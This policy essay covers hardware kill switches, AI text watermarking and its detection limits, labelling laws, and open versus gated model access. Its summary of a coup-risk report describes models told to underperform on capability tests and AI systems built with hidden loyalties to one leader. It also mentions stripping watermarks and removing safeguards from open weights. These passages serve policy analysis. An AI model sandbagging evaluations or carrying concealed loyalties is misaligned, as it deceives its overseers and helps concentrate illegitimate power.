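The United States tried to build government access into hardware once before. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed to encrypt telephone calls. Each chip had its own key, and the government would keep half of it with the National Institute of Standards and Technology and half with an office of the Treasury. Investigators with legal authority for a wiretap could obtain both halves and listen.

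Each chip sent a block of data with every call, which let the government recover the call's encryption key. The receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it got a valid block. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the test for a valid block relied on a checksum of only 16 bits, which has 65,536 possible values. A user trying random blocks would need about 40 minutes on average to find one that the chip accepted. The user could then use the NSA's strong encryption without the government being able to recover the key. The search took too long for most phone calls but was practical for email.

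Almost no one except the Justice Department bought the phones, and the administration had given up on the chip by 1996. Foreign customers had little reason to want a phone whose keys were held by the US government, and free programs such as PGP offered encryption without giving the government a key.

Reber cited Clipper against kill switches, and the comparison fits them well because in both cases the government would hold keys that gave it power over other people's devices, and that thieves would have good reason to steal. The comparison is less fair to location checks, since Clipper could expose what people said, while a signed reply reveals only a distance. However, people could avoid Clipper by buying a different phone, while a company that needs the most powerful AI chips has very few suppliers, and a legal mandate could cover all of them.

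Judging by Clipper, secrecy also makes such designs worse. The NSA kept the encryption method classified, and an outsider found the flaw in the access system within about a year. Supporters of FlexHEG have partly learned this lesson and recommend open-source designs for the security processor.

### Surveillance and control at home

Civil-liberties critics worry as much for chip owners in the chipmaker's own country as for foreign ones. O'Gara and colleagues admit that governments could use carelessly designed controls to increase surveillance and suppress legitimate activities. Ansari relays a warning that corrupt or oppressive policymakers could misuse a registry of chips. The Chip Security Act concerns exports, but a chipmaker would probably not want to make a separate version for Americans. American data centres might then contain the mechanism too, unused until a later government turned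 it on.

Expiring licences would make abuse particularly easy to hide. Suppose a university is in a public dispute with the administration when the licence for its computing cluster comes up for renewal. The licensing office can say it has a backlog, and the cluster slows to 1% of its speed at the end of the month. The office doesn't need to accuse the university of anything or issue an order that a judge could review.

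Supporters reply that the rules should apply only to large data-centre chips, which addresses the worst fear, that officials could switch off somebody's laptop. However, most people use advanced AI through a data centre, so a government that can stop those chips can also cut off people who have never owned one. The rules might also expand, because officials worried about misuse will want to cover smaller chips as small models become more capable. Ansari cites research that this would disrupt many harmless academic and business uses.

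Supporters also want the chips to report as little as possible. A location check could tell the government only whether a chip was inside its permitted area. But a check that reports less also proves less, and a government that wants to know who is renting a chip in Singapore will soon ask for customer records too. The March version of the bill would let Commerce keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip, and Rehman wants to make that record compulsory. The purpose of Fleet Intelligence has already changed. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as a way for customers to monitor their own chips, and less than a year later made it a condition for neoclouds. Faisal reports that Fleet Intelligence can track processors for US government audits.

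The remaining reply is to share the keys among n organisations and require signatures from k of them for a licence. The chips then stop if n − k + 1 holders refuse, because fewer than k are left to sign. With five holders, one refusal is enough to shut everyone down if all five must sign, while three refusals are needed if three must sign. Requiring only two signatures raises the number of refusals needed to four, but it also lets any two holders authorise a training run that the other three consider dangerous.

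Owners would be safer if signatures were required only to change the rules, and chips kept running under the old rules until a change was signed. A holder could not then hurt a critic by withholding a signature. But an owner who was already doing something dangerous could continue until enough holders agreed to act.

The key holders also have to be independent of one another. Different agencies held the two halves of each Clipper key, but both answered to the same president. Petrie and colleagues propose requiring approval from all or a majority of a set of governments, which would be much harder for one leader to control. But rival governments would have to agree on which chips may run, and requiring unanimous approval would give each of them a veto over the others' data centres.

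## The case for marking AI output instead of restricting users

A provider that marks its model's output doesn't have to decide who may use the model. Anyone can ask for a speech, a photograph or a song, and the result carries a signal that a machine produced it. If somebody later passes the photograph off as real, a newspaper or a court can check for the signal. Supporters see marking as the least restrictive way to control AI because it deals with deception after it happens and leaves everyone free to use the model.

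The argument applies only to harms that depend on hiding where something came from. OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 in 2019, which included fake news and impersonation, were mostly of this kind. But a watermark doesn't make a working exploit or instructions for making a pathogen any less dangerous. Marking could replace a ban on imitating voices, or a rule that only verified users may generate political advertising, but not the controls on hacking and virology.

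### How a text watermark works

A language model writes by giving each word in its vocabulary a score and then picking one at random, with higher-scoring words more likely to be picked. Often several words would fit. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and", which could continue with "grey" or "overcast". A watermark leaves a pattern across many such choices.

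*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) describes the best-known method. Before choosing each word, the software combines a secret key with the preceding words to produce a random-looking number. It uses that number to split the vocabulary into favoured words and the rest, then adds a small bonus to the score of every favoured word. The split changes with each word, so the text doesn't overuse the same few words and readers don't notice the watermark. Where only one word is right, the bonus is usually too small to change the choice.

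A detector with the same key can recreate every split and count how many favoured words the text contains. It then calculates:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here g is the number of favoured words in the text, T is the total number of words, and γ is the share of the vocabulary that the key marks as favoured at each step. In text written without the watermark, about γT words are favoured by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of chance departures from γT. So z is the number of standard deviations by which g exceeds γT.

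Suppose a text has 200 words, the key favours half the vocabulary, and the detector finds 140 favoured words. Chance would give about 100, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7.07:

z = (140 − 100) / 7.07 ≈ 5.7

An unmarked text would score this high about once in 130 million times. If the detector flags everything above z = 4, it should wrongly flag about 3 unmarked texts in 100,000. Length matters a great deal. A 50-word text with the same share of favoured words has 35 of them, which gives a z of only 2.8, and the detector would let it pass. (Real systems count tokens instead of words, but the arithmetic is the same.)

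These error rates assume that each word is an independent test, which isn't true when text repeats. In *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023) ran detectors on 100,000 Wikipedia texts with ten different keys and found many more false alarms than the formula predicts. One ordinary passage about a genus of insects contained so many repeated line breaks that the calculated odds of its score arising by chance were 1 in 10²¹. Counting each repeated sequence only once brought the error rate down to roughly the predicted level. A provider can therefore fix the problem, but someone accused because of a z-score would want to know whether the provider had done so.

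Claude and Google's Gemini use a gentler method called SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. The software draws several candidate words from the model's ordinary choices and runs a knockout tournament between them, deciding each match by scores calculated from the key and the preceding words. In its gentlest setting, this changes only the source of the randomness, not the odds of any word. Anthropic compares it to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The game feels the same to the players, but someone who knows pi can later work out where the moves came from.

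### How well detection works

Watermarks now in use perform worse than the worked example suggests. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models, using a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked texts. The detector caught 39% of marked 200-token passages and 56–59% of marked 400-token passages. On computer code it did little better than guessing, because code leaves a model few choices about which token to write next. The watermark had no measurable effect on the quality of prose and reduced the correctness of code by at most about three percentage points.

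The companies may use stronger settings or better detectors than this test did, but they haven't published figures that would show whether they do. Light editing usually leaves enough of the mark to detect. Thorough paraphrasing or translation weakens or removes it, and Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, conclude that no text watermark can withstand someone who adapts to it. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also leave out the watermarking step. So a propaganda agency with technical staff will probably avoid detection, while a pensioner who used Claude to polish a letter to the council may not. This weakens the claim that marking can replace restrictions, even when the concern is deception.

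### Signed metadata and marks in images

Files such as photographs can also carry a label. When the software creates an image, it writes a short record of how it made the image and computes a hash of the image. It signs both and attaches them to the file, so anyone with the public key can check that nobody has altered the image since. The main standard is C2PA, which camera makers and photo-editing software also use. IPTC, a body that sets technical standards for news media, considers C2PA the only technology that meets the EU's description of signed metadata.

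A signed label is hard to fake but easy to lose, since screenshots and some file format conversions don't preserve it. Providers therefore add a watermark to the image itself by making tiny changes to its pixels. JD Supra's *EU AI Act* explains that such marks should survive ordinary processing like compression and cropping. Google and OpenAI both put SynthID watermarks in the images their models generate (Simons, 2026, *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text*).

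The label contains whatever the software's maker chose to record. Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude*, a public web page that reads these labels, states that they contain no identifying information about the user. A newspaper might want its photographer's name in the label, but a photographer covering a protest in a police state would not.

### From a model to an account

The watermark in the worked example shows only whether a text came from a model that used a particular key. A multi-bit watermark also carries a message, such as an account number. A message of b bits can distinguish 2ᵇ accounts, so 20 bits are enough for about a million. In *Advancing Beyond Identification*, Yoo, Ahn and Kwak (2023) embedded more than 32 bits to help trace people who misuse a model. Even 32 bits would cover about 4.3 billion accounts. *HiMark* (2026) also presents multi-bit marks as a way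 to assign responsibility for generated text.

The software embeds the number by writing it in binary and assigning each word of the text to one of the digits. If the digit is 1, the model is more likely to choose the word from one half of the vocabulary, and if it is 0, from the other half. The detector recovers each digit by checking which half is more common among the words assigned to it.

Recovering an account number takes much more text than simple detection. Suppose again that the model picks a favoured word 70% of the time, and that the account number has 20 digits. A 200-word text has only 10 words for each digit, so the detector would read a single digit correctly about 90% of the time, but all 20 only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). With 1,000 words, or 50 for each digit, it would recover the whole number about 97% of the time. Error-correcting codes could improve these rates, but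 a short anonymous post would still be much harder to trace than a long essay.

Another approach is to give each account its own key and test a text against all of them. The more keys the provider tries, the likelier it is that one of them will fit by accident. If p is the chance of an accidental match with one key and M is the number of keys, the chance of at least one accidental match is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴹ

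The score in the worked example had a p of about 1 in 130 million. With a million keys, the chance of an accidental match rises to about 1 in 130, which is far too high for a criminal accusation. The provider would have to require a higher score, and would then miss more of the texts its users generated.

Fernandez and colleagues tested this kind of tracing with 1,000 simulated users who each generated 100 texts. When they extrapolated to 100,000 users, with a threshold that would wrongly flag one unmarked text in a million, they could identify the source of about half the marked texts. They found no false accusations, meaning cases where the detector recognises a marked text but names the wrong user. The result is impressive for texts that averaged only about 150 tokens, but nobody had edited them.

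A provider that keeps records may not need a user number. An investigator can identify the company from the ordinary watermark, and the company can then search its records for the passage and find the account. If it has also checked the customer's identity, it can link the account to a name. The EU's code of practice on marking treats such logging as an optional supplement, and the law firm PLMJ says in its *Informative Note* that logging suits text better than images. Anthropic could in principle trace a Fable 5 text this way during the 30 days it keeps customer data.

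### Who holds the key

Anyone with the secret key can test any text they obtain without the author's knowledge. With the methods described above, they can also forge the mark by writing text full of favoured words. Outsiders have sometimes forged marks without the key. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) notes that attackers can work out how some watermarks operate and then remove or imitate them. A forger could make a dissident's own article look machine-written or, if marks carried account numbers, make someone else's article look as though the dissident had generated it.

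Google and Anthropic each control their own watermark and detector. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says the text detector is in private preview for eligible organisations, including regulators, law enforcement, journalists, researchers and European civil-society groups. Some businesses can also use it on their own Claude output. Anthropic plans to expand access, but members of the public cannot yet use the detector, so a person accused of generating a pamphlet cannot test it, even though the police may be able to.

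Anthropic says that neither its watermark nor its key contains information that could identify a user, but Nemecek and colleagues point out that an outsider cannot confirm this. If the company gave each customer a separate key, it could trace a text to its source by checking which key matched, and the text would look the same. They don't suggest that Anthropic does this, but they object that neither the company nor its critics can prove whether it does without an independent audit of the keys, which no accredited body exists to carry out.

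*Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) shows how difficult outside checks are, but also suggests a partial test. Desyatirikov asked Claude models thousands of questions designed to reveal a watermark's preferences. The planned test was inconclusive for Fable 5.1, partly because the model refused many of the requests. But after Anthropic listed Sonnet 5 as watermarked, that model's choices developed a pattern very similar to Fable's, which suggests that the two share a key. Users in different countries could ask the same questions and compare their patterns. If the patterns matched, it would be hard to believe that every account had its own key. But if a provider assigned special keys to only a handful of people, a comparison among volunteers would probably miss them.

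### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text since 2 August 2026. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) explains that providers of older systems had until 2 December to comply and can now be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Organisations that use AI must also disclose deepfakes, and must disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

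The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary guide to complying with the law, sets out the details. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to the Commission. Signatories put signed metadata in files that can hold it and watermark text longer than 200 tokens. At that length, the detector in Nemecek and colleagues' test missed most marked passages. Because marks in text may be less reliable, the code lets providers restrict the text detector to verified experts. It encourages richer metadata without privacy-sensitive information, and recommends a separate field for such information if a user asks for it or it is strictly necessary.

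China's labelling measures took effect in September 2025. They require visible labels on much AI-generated content, and hidden labels in file metadata that contain the provider's name or code and a number for the content. Platforms must check for hidden labels and tell readers when they find one. If there is no label but the platform detects signs of AI, it must label the post as suspected AI content. A user can ask a provider for content without the visible label, but the provider must then keep a record of who received it for at least six months.

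California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio, but not text, from providers with more than a million monthly users. A 2025 amendment set providers' duties to begin on 2 August 2026. Providers must include a hidden disclosure that gives their name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. They must also offer the public a free detector, which must not reveal personal information about the user.

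| Rules | Text included? | Identity of the provider | Identity of the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Yes | Not required by the Act itself | Not required; the code advises against private data in metadata |
| China's labelling measures | Yes | Name or code in the metadata | Not in the mark; the provider records who received content without a visible label |
| California's AI Transparency Act | No | Name in the hidden disclosure | Not required; the public detector must not reveal it |

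None of these rules requires the mark to include a user's name. But China's content number and California's unique identifier could both lead back to an account if the provider stores them with its customer records. The danger is greater in China, where a separate rule from 2023 requires providers of synthetic-media services to verify users' real identities before letting them publish.

Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024. Anthropic announced a watermark in August 2026 for models released from that month on. By early December its list of watermarked models went back to Claude Opus 3, from 2024, though several older models may lack the mark under some settings. OpenAI had built a text watermark by 2024 but decided not to release it. It worried that even a low error rate would flag many innocent people, and that watermarking would disproportionately affect non-native speakers, who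 rely more on AI to write. It has since signed the EU code, which covers text.

Anthropic applies its watermark worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit it by region. A law passed in Brussels therefore affects the text Claude writes for people in Nairobi and Dallas. Users cannot turn the watermark off, and Nemecek and colleagues cite press reports that some cancelled their subscriptions in protest.

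### Feared uses and documented ones

The most serious fear is that a government will use marks to find its critics. This does not seem to have been documented with AI watermarks so far, but printers offer a precedent for the technique. In 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, decoded a grid of tiny yellow dots that some Xerox colour printers put on every page. The dots recorded the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing, and most owners didn't know about them. In 2017 Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, leaked a classified report, and a news site published a scan on which similar dots were still visible. The dots may have played no part in identifying her, since the FBI's account of the investigation relied on other evidence, including a log that narrowed the search to the six people who had printed the report.

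Supporters of watermarking reply that the mark need not contain a user number, and both Google's published method and Anthropic's stated policy leave it out. That is the right design, but a provider could add a number later, by choice or under a government order, and readers would see no difference. *Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking For Large Language Models* (2025), which proposes a multi-bit method, acknowledges the privacy risk and recommends that providers anonymise or encrypt the embedded message. Encryption would keep strangers from reading an account number, but it would not stop the provider or an official who could give the provider orders.

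False accusation is probably a more common danger. A detector with a 1% false positive rate would flag about 100 of 10,000 essays that students wrote themselves. A mark can also mislead when the detector is right. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that a press release drafted by a person could carry an AI signature after Claude tidied or translated it. Anthropic replies that proofreading leaves very little for the watermark to attach to, but accepts that Claude's translations carry the mark, since Claude chooses every word. If Claude translated a refugee's Tigrinya account of torture into English, the translation would be marked, and a hostile government could dismiss it as machine-made. Anthropic says that a mark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited.

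Public detectors would help people contest such claims, because the accused could run the same test as the accuser. They would also let someone trying to remove a mark check whether it was gone. Nemecek and colleagues describe watermarks that anyone can verify with a public key but only the provider can create, so having the detector would not be enough to forge one. *CredID* (2024) proposes that trusted third parties take part in verification alongside the provider. Delbianco and colleagues propose that detectors issue signed reports, which would at least give an accused person a document to challenge. *Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking* advises against treating a mark as the only evidence when the stakes are high. A student facing expulsion should be able to rely on that rule whichever detector the university uses.

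Marking AI output could also change how people treat unmarked speech. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, complains that a mark only machines can read tells nothing to somebody who receives the image in a group chat. Platforms can solve this by displaying the label, as China requires. But a platform that displays labels may come to distrust files without them. It could demote or refuse unsigned files, and a witness who, for safety, had stripped the metadata from a video of police violence would lose their audience. None of the three sets of rules orders platforms to refuse unmarked content. China's rules come closest to creating this problem, because a platform that wrongly suspects a genuine video must label it as suspected AI.

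Making identifying metadata optional, as is usually proposed, protects the witness only as long as platforms accept files without it. A law that requires AI providers to mark their output could also forbid platforms to treat a missing human author's signature as evidence that a file is fake. The witness could then post the video anonymously, and viewers would have to judge its authenticity by other means, such as a second recording of the same event.

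## The case against gates: open models, shared access and exclusion

Identity checks, capability locks, export orders and chip licences all give somebody the power to refuse a user. Opponents of these gates disagree about why that is dangerous. Advocates of open weights object that whoever runs a gate can close it on anyone. Some researchers worry more about the people inside the gate, who might end up with sole access to the strongest AI and use it to seize power. Many people outside the United States object that Americans run most of the gates. These worries need different remedies. A law that guaranteed every American access to the best hosted models would do nothing for a user in Ankara, and little to restrain a chief executive who privately had a better model.

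### Copies that nobody can withdraw

The argument for open weights starts from the difference between using a model as a service and possessing its weights. *No longer a fable, not a myth either*, an opinion piece from Türkiye's state broadcaster TRT World, describes hosted access as monitored, rate-limited and revocable, and calls weights "portable strategic capacity".

Suppose a newspaper uses a hosted model to search leaked government contracts. An angry ministry could press the provider to close the account, and the newspaper might lose the tool the same day. If the newspaper ran an open-weight model on its own computers, the ministry would have to seize the computers, which is slower and more visible, and it would have to do the same at every other newspaper.

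An open copy of a model can also help someone who never uses it. A ministry or company that can cut off a user's access can win concessions just by hinting that it might, but the hint works less well on a user who has an open copy as a backup. The copy also stays the same, whereas a vendor can change a hosted model overnight. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) lists competition, open science and the spread of technology as further benefits. Ball thought the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed their extra risks, but warned that this could change with later models.

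However, open weights weaken only the power to withhold a model. A ministry's surveillance department can download the same file as a newspaper, and it probably has more chips. If the ministry can run 1,000 copies and the newspaper can run one, releasing the weights may help the ministry more. The developer can also keep its next model closed, so the protection weakens as the downloaded model becomes outdated.

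### Sole use of the strongest AI

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, published *AI-Enabled Coups* in 2025. The report is about AI much more capable than the systems of that year, and considers what could happen once AI surpasses top human experts at weapons design, hacking, persuasion and strategic planning.

It starts from the fact that even dictators need other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and civil servants can leak a plan. Sufficiently advanced AI could do their work without refusing. Forethought estimates that if AI becomes as efficient as the human brain, one developer could run 1 to 10 billion copies by 2030. Each would work around the clock, about five times a person's hours, so together they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people.

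If everyone had advanced AI systems, rivals could still restrain each other. But Forethought expects the number of leading developers to shrink as costs rise and as the first company to automate AI research pulls ahead. A government might also merge the developers into one project for security. By April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions.

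Access could also narrow within each company, and safety controls add to that danger. As models become more dangerous, developers will give fewer employees full use of them. A chief executive could demand an exemption for the sake of productivity, or a head of state for national security. Once AI does the research, the company also has less reason to give human researchers access. Outsiders might not notice, since the few people with full access could tell a model to do badly on tests of its abilities.

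A small group in this position could develop autonomous weapons without recruiting engineers who might talk, or hack weapons the army already has. It wouldn't need most of the army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the head of a government AI project replaces the researchers with AI systems that answer to him alone. These systems build a hidden loyalty to him into each new generation of AI, including the one that runs the army's robots.

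The argument depends heavily on how far ahead the leader is. Suppose the work that AI can do for a given cost doubles every year. A developer six months ahead could then do about 1.4 times (2^0.5) as much as its rivals for the same cost, which they could probably cope with. If automated research cut the doubling time to one month, the same lead would let the developer do 64 times (2^6) as much. Someone who doubts that progress will accelerate this much can accept the rest of the argument and still think a coup unlikely.

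The remedy is to share access, though not always with everyone. Forethought thinks developers could publish most abilities with negligible risk, and treats the relevant exceptions separately:

| Ability | Who should have it |
|---|---|
| Military | Few people, with several government bodies overseeing development and use |
| Hacking | First those who secure critical systems, then others, with several parties monitoring use |
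| AI research | The developer's employees and outside auditors |
| Strategic planning | The public where possible; otherwise employees, board members, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments |

This table could be read as a defence of gates, and for hacking it is close to what Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. Forethought objects to a gate that leaves one person with access. Withholding an ability from everybody is safe only if nobody can get round the restriction. If a developer switches off a virology module for all its customers, any executive who can switch it back on can still use it.

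Sharing a model also doesn't give others the computing power needed to use it. An auditor with the same model as the company but a thousandth of its chips might not find a loyalty that the company had spent months hiding in the model. This is why Forethought also wants developers to disclose how they use their computing power.

In practice, a leader close to seizing power could cancel shared access. Forethought replies that many people would seize power only if an easy chance came along, so removing that chance could prevent most attempts. It also suggests contracts that give both the government and the company a veto over especially dangerous uses, since neither could change the terms alone. The White House memorandum of June 2026 makes such contracts harder to write, because it is meant to stop companies from cutting off the security agencies' access.

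### Users who have no vote

The US directive of 12 June 2026 targeted foreigners but also cut off Americans. According to TRT World, this happened because Anthropic could not quickly and reliably work out who was allowed to keep access. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

An American who disliked the directive could complain to a member of Congress and vote in November, but a hospital manager in Brazil who had built a scheduling system on Fable 5 could do neither. People also depend on foreign gas and medicines without having a vote in the country that supplies them, but their own country can stockpile a few weeks' supply of those, which it can't do with answers from a hosted model.

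The record in 2026 only partly supports TRT World's expectation that access to the best models will depend increasingly on alliances. Users in allied countries may well get the most restricted models sooner, but being an ally was no protection from Washington's sudden directive in June, which treated Canadians the same as Russians. OpenAI also normally serves many countries that aren't American allies, including Nicaragua, Eritrea and Myanmar.

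RUSI reports that Microsoft tried to reassure Europeans by promising to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its European cloud services. This promise is worth more than a vague commitment, but a customer could still lose the service while the judges considered the case.

### Who is shut out

OpenAI's *Supported Countries and Territories* lists where customers may use its API. It includes 185 of the 193 members of the United Nations. The missing eight are Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria and Venezuela. About 1.7 billion people live in these countries, a fifth of the world's population, and roughly four-fifths of them live in China, where the government also blocks ChatGPT.

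The rule can still affect people who have moved abroad. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, the company blocks anyone who pays with a method from an unsupported country. A Venezuelan nurse in Madrid who paid with a bank card from home would be blocked, even though OpenAI serves Spain.

Anthropic's rule against companies with majority owners in places such as China also applies across borders. It excludes a payroll company in Malaysia with a 60% Chinese owner, even if all its staff and customers are Malaysian. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) justifies the rule mainly by saying that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, which is a real risk related to ownership. But Anthropic also says that such companies could use its models to compete with trusted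 American and allied technology firms, a concern about rivalry that would apply equally to a company that posed no danger to anyone.

The temporary exclusion in June applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. An engineer on a work visa who had helped train Fable 5 could no longer lawfully use it, regardless of the results of the company's own security checks.

Many proposed rules apply to models above some threshold, and these rules can come to exclude small companies as development gets cheaper. Ball estimates that an ability becomes about ten times cheaper within a year. At that rate, a model just above the threshold that costs $100 million to develop now would cost about $10 million next year and $1 million the year after. A rule written for three or four very large companies would then apply to start-ups that can't afford lawyers to interpret it.

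Ball points out that developers of open-weight models often can't watch for dangerous requests and can never guarantee that their safeguards will stay in place. A safety law that required such monitoring or guarantees could therefore ban open models at the frontier without mentioning them.

Independent evaluators who test models for safety and security need more access as the models become more sophisticated. In its code of practice for general-purpose models, the EU asks developers to provide "appropriate access", but RUSI complains that the code does not define this. Companies are also reluctant to open their models to the EU's AI Office, because it is their regulator. RUSI adds that some security researchers don't know what kind of access a company has given them. If they find no flaw, they can't tell whether the model is safe or their access was too narrow.

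### National models and Chinese weights

Governments have responded with plans for their own AI, some much further along than others. In June RUSI reported that a group of companies would design Britain's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". The partners include BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK, which belongs to a French group. The European Commission has an open-source strategy and a proposed law to expand cloud and AI infrastructure. Türkiye has announced Bilge, a family of models built around Turkish language and data. These were mostly statements of intent when RUSI and TRT World described them.

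Other projects have produced usable models. The United Arab Emirates has published versions of Falcon since 2023, and Singapore's national programme has published its SEA-LION models for the languages of Southeast Asia. UlizaLlama, built for Swahili speakers, and India's Sarvam are also working models. But a model that answers well in Swahili may not be able to replace Fable 5 for repairing a bank's software.

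A country also needs somewhere to run its model. TRT World, which is sympathetic to these projects, says that a country that lacks data centres, high-end chips, energy and skilled staff will not become autonomous by having a national model. India and South Korea are expanding their computing capacity alongside their models. This will probably do more for their independence than the models, because a country with enough chips can run any open-weight model. But it still depends on the countries that export chips unless it makes its own.

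For many governments, using someone else's weights is cheaper than training their own, and those weights are often Chinese. RUSI reports that Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded family of models on Hugging Face, that Singapore's programme now builds on it, and that Huawei markets DeepSeek's models in Africa and Latin America. Singapore's decision is the best evidence of a turn to Chinese models, because marketing may not lead to adoption and download counts can include repeat downloads by the same person.

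RUSI warns that American restrictions will push more countries this way. That is plausible, but RUSI wrote within weeks of the June directive, so Qwen's popularity must mostly have come from earlier causes, such as price and the freedom to alter the model. A government that has downloaded Qwen can keep using it if relations with Beijing break down, but it cannot be sure of getting the next version, particularly if China adopts the export limits it proposed in October.

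### Private certifiers instead of a state gate

Some American critics of state control want someone other than a government agency to set the rules. In Ball's proposal, the government would authorise several private bodies to certify AI developers. Joining one would be voluntary, and each body would check that its members met a high standard of care. In return, the law would protect members from tort claims (lawsuits by injured people) over what customers did with their models.

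The standard might cover resistance to jailbreaks, monitoring for illicit requests, and government testing of models for national-security risks before release. The certifier would oversee the whole company, because developers now change their models almost weekly and a certificate for one version would soon be out of date. Ball prefers several competing certifiers to a central regulator, which is unlikely to adapt quickly enough.

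The plan would make some kinds of political pressure harder. A president who wanted to punish a developer could pressure its certifier, but the developer could switch certifiers or leave the scheme and risk lawsuits. The president's officials might still authorise only politically friendly certifiers, though. Certifiers might also compete for developers by being lenient, and Ball includes safeguards against this.

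Victims of misuse would be among those worse off. If a criminal used a certified model to lock a hospital's records, the hospital could not sue the developer, only the criminal, whom it would probably never find. Users whom a developer had refused would gain little unless the certifier's standard also covered how the developer treats applicants. A private certificate also would not stop the Commerce Department from sending a letter like the one in June.

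### The right to compute

State legislators have tried to limit government gates directly. According to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025), legislators in the 50 states were considering 986 AI bills that year. Montana's bill was unusual because it restricted regulators.

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) protects the private ownership and use of "computational resources" for lawful purposes. The term includes hardware, software, algorithms and machine learning, so it would cover an open-weight model on somebody's computer. State or local restrictions on such use that infringe rights to property and free expression must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. An interest counts as compelling only if the government can't achieve it by less restrictive means.

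The act gives four examples of compelling interests: requiring a risk policy for critical infrastructure controlled by AI, dealing with fraud, protecting people from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes, and stopping nuisances caused by data centres. The list omits biological weapons, but it is not exhaustive, and a court would surely treat preventing an epidemic as compelling. Before passing the act, the legislature dropped the bill's requirement for a way to shut down AI-controlled infrastructure, leaving only the risk policy.

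If a Montana city required a licence to run any open-weight model above a certain size, a resident could challenge the rule under the state's right-to-compute act. The city would then have to explain why punishing actual misuse was not enough. The act restricts only state and local government, so it would not apply if Anthropic closed the same resident's account. It also gives way to federal law. Montanans who lost access to Fable 5 in June therefore could not use the act to get it back.

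Few states have followed Montana, which has enacted a right-to-compute law. In *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* (2026), LSSC, a group that opposes state limits on local government, counted five right-to-compute bills in late April: two in New Hampshire and one each in Ohio, South Carolina and Virginia. Most drew on a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group. Its affiliate ALEC Action wrote in *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* (2026) that New Hampshire would be only the second state to enact such a law.

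New Hampshire did not become the second state to enact a right to compute that spring. New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026) records a 15–0 committee vote for the bill and its passage by the House, but the Senate sent it for further study in May. A proposed constitutional amendment, which would have been harder for later legislators to undo, had already failed. In Ohio, a House committee had approved the state's bill by August, according to Ohio House's *House Bill 392*, but the full House had not passed it. The Ohio Legislative Service Commission explains that the bill as introduced would protect developing and deploying computing resources as well as using and possessing them, which would help people who publish open models.

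Gizmodo's *Right to Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US* notes that these laws arrived as large companies were racing to build data centres, and would make it harder for states and cities to regulate AI. It is reasonable to suspect that the laws would benefit those companies, since a company with 100,000 chips owns computing resources too and can afford better lawyers than a hobbyist. Montana's exception for nuisances partly addresses this concern, because a town could still act against a noisy data centre.

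### Removed safeguards, lost files and scarce chips

Critics of open weights object that anyone who has them can remove a model's safeguards, often with little computing power, as Ball acknowledges. This is a reason not to publish dangerous models. It barely applies to Forethought's remedy, because several parties would monitor the people who received dangerous abilities. It also doesn't answer the foreign user's complaint, since a Brazilian has no vote in American elections whether or not open models are safe, but it makes open weights a riskier way to address that complaint.

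A developer also can't undo a release. The newspaper can rely on its copy because the developer can't take it back, but the developer can't take back a criminal's copy either. A developer that waits too long can still publish later, so this objection is a good argument for delay but a weaker one for keeping a model closed for ever. A developer could also delete a dangerous module before publishing the rest, which would leave the newspaper with nearly everything it needs.

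The same objection applies to shared access if the recipients get the weights. Suppose 20 organisations each have an independent 2% chance of having their copy stolen in a given year. The chance of at least one theft that year is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Giving them monitored online access instead avoids creating 20 more copies that could be stolen, but it lets whoever hosts the model cut them off.

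The scarcity of chips is a problem for both the newspaper and the national projects. A model with 30 billion weights, stored at half a byte each, takes up 15 gigabytes and runs on a good gaming computer. One with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so the newspaper would need at least 13 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. Scarcity also makes matters worse for Forethought's argument, because whoever owns most of the chips can run far more copies of a model than everyone else, even if its weights are public.

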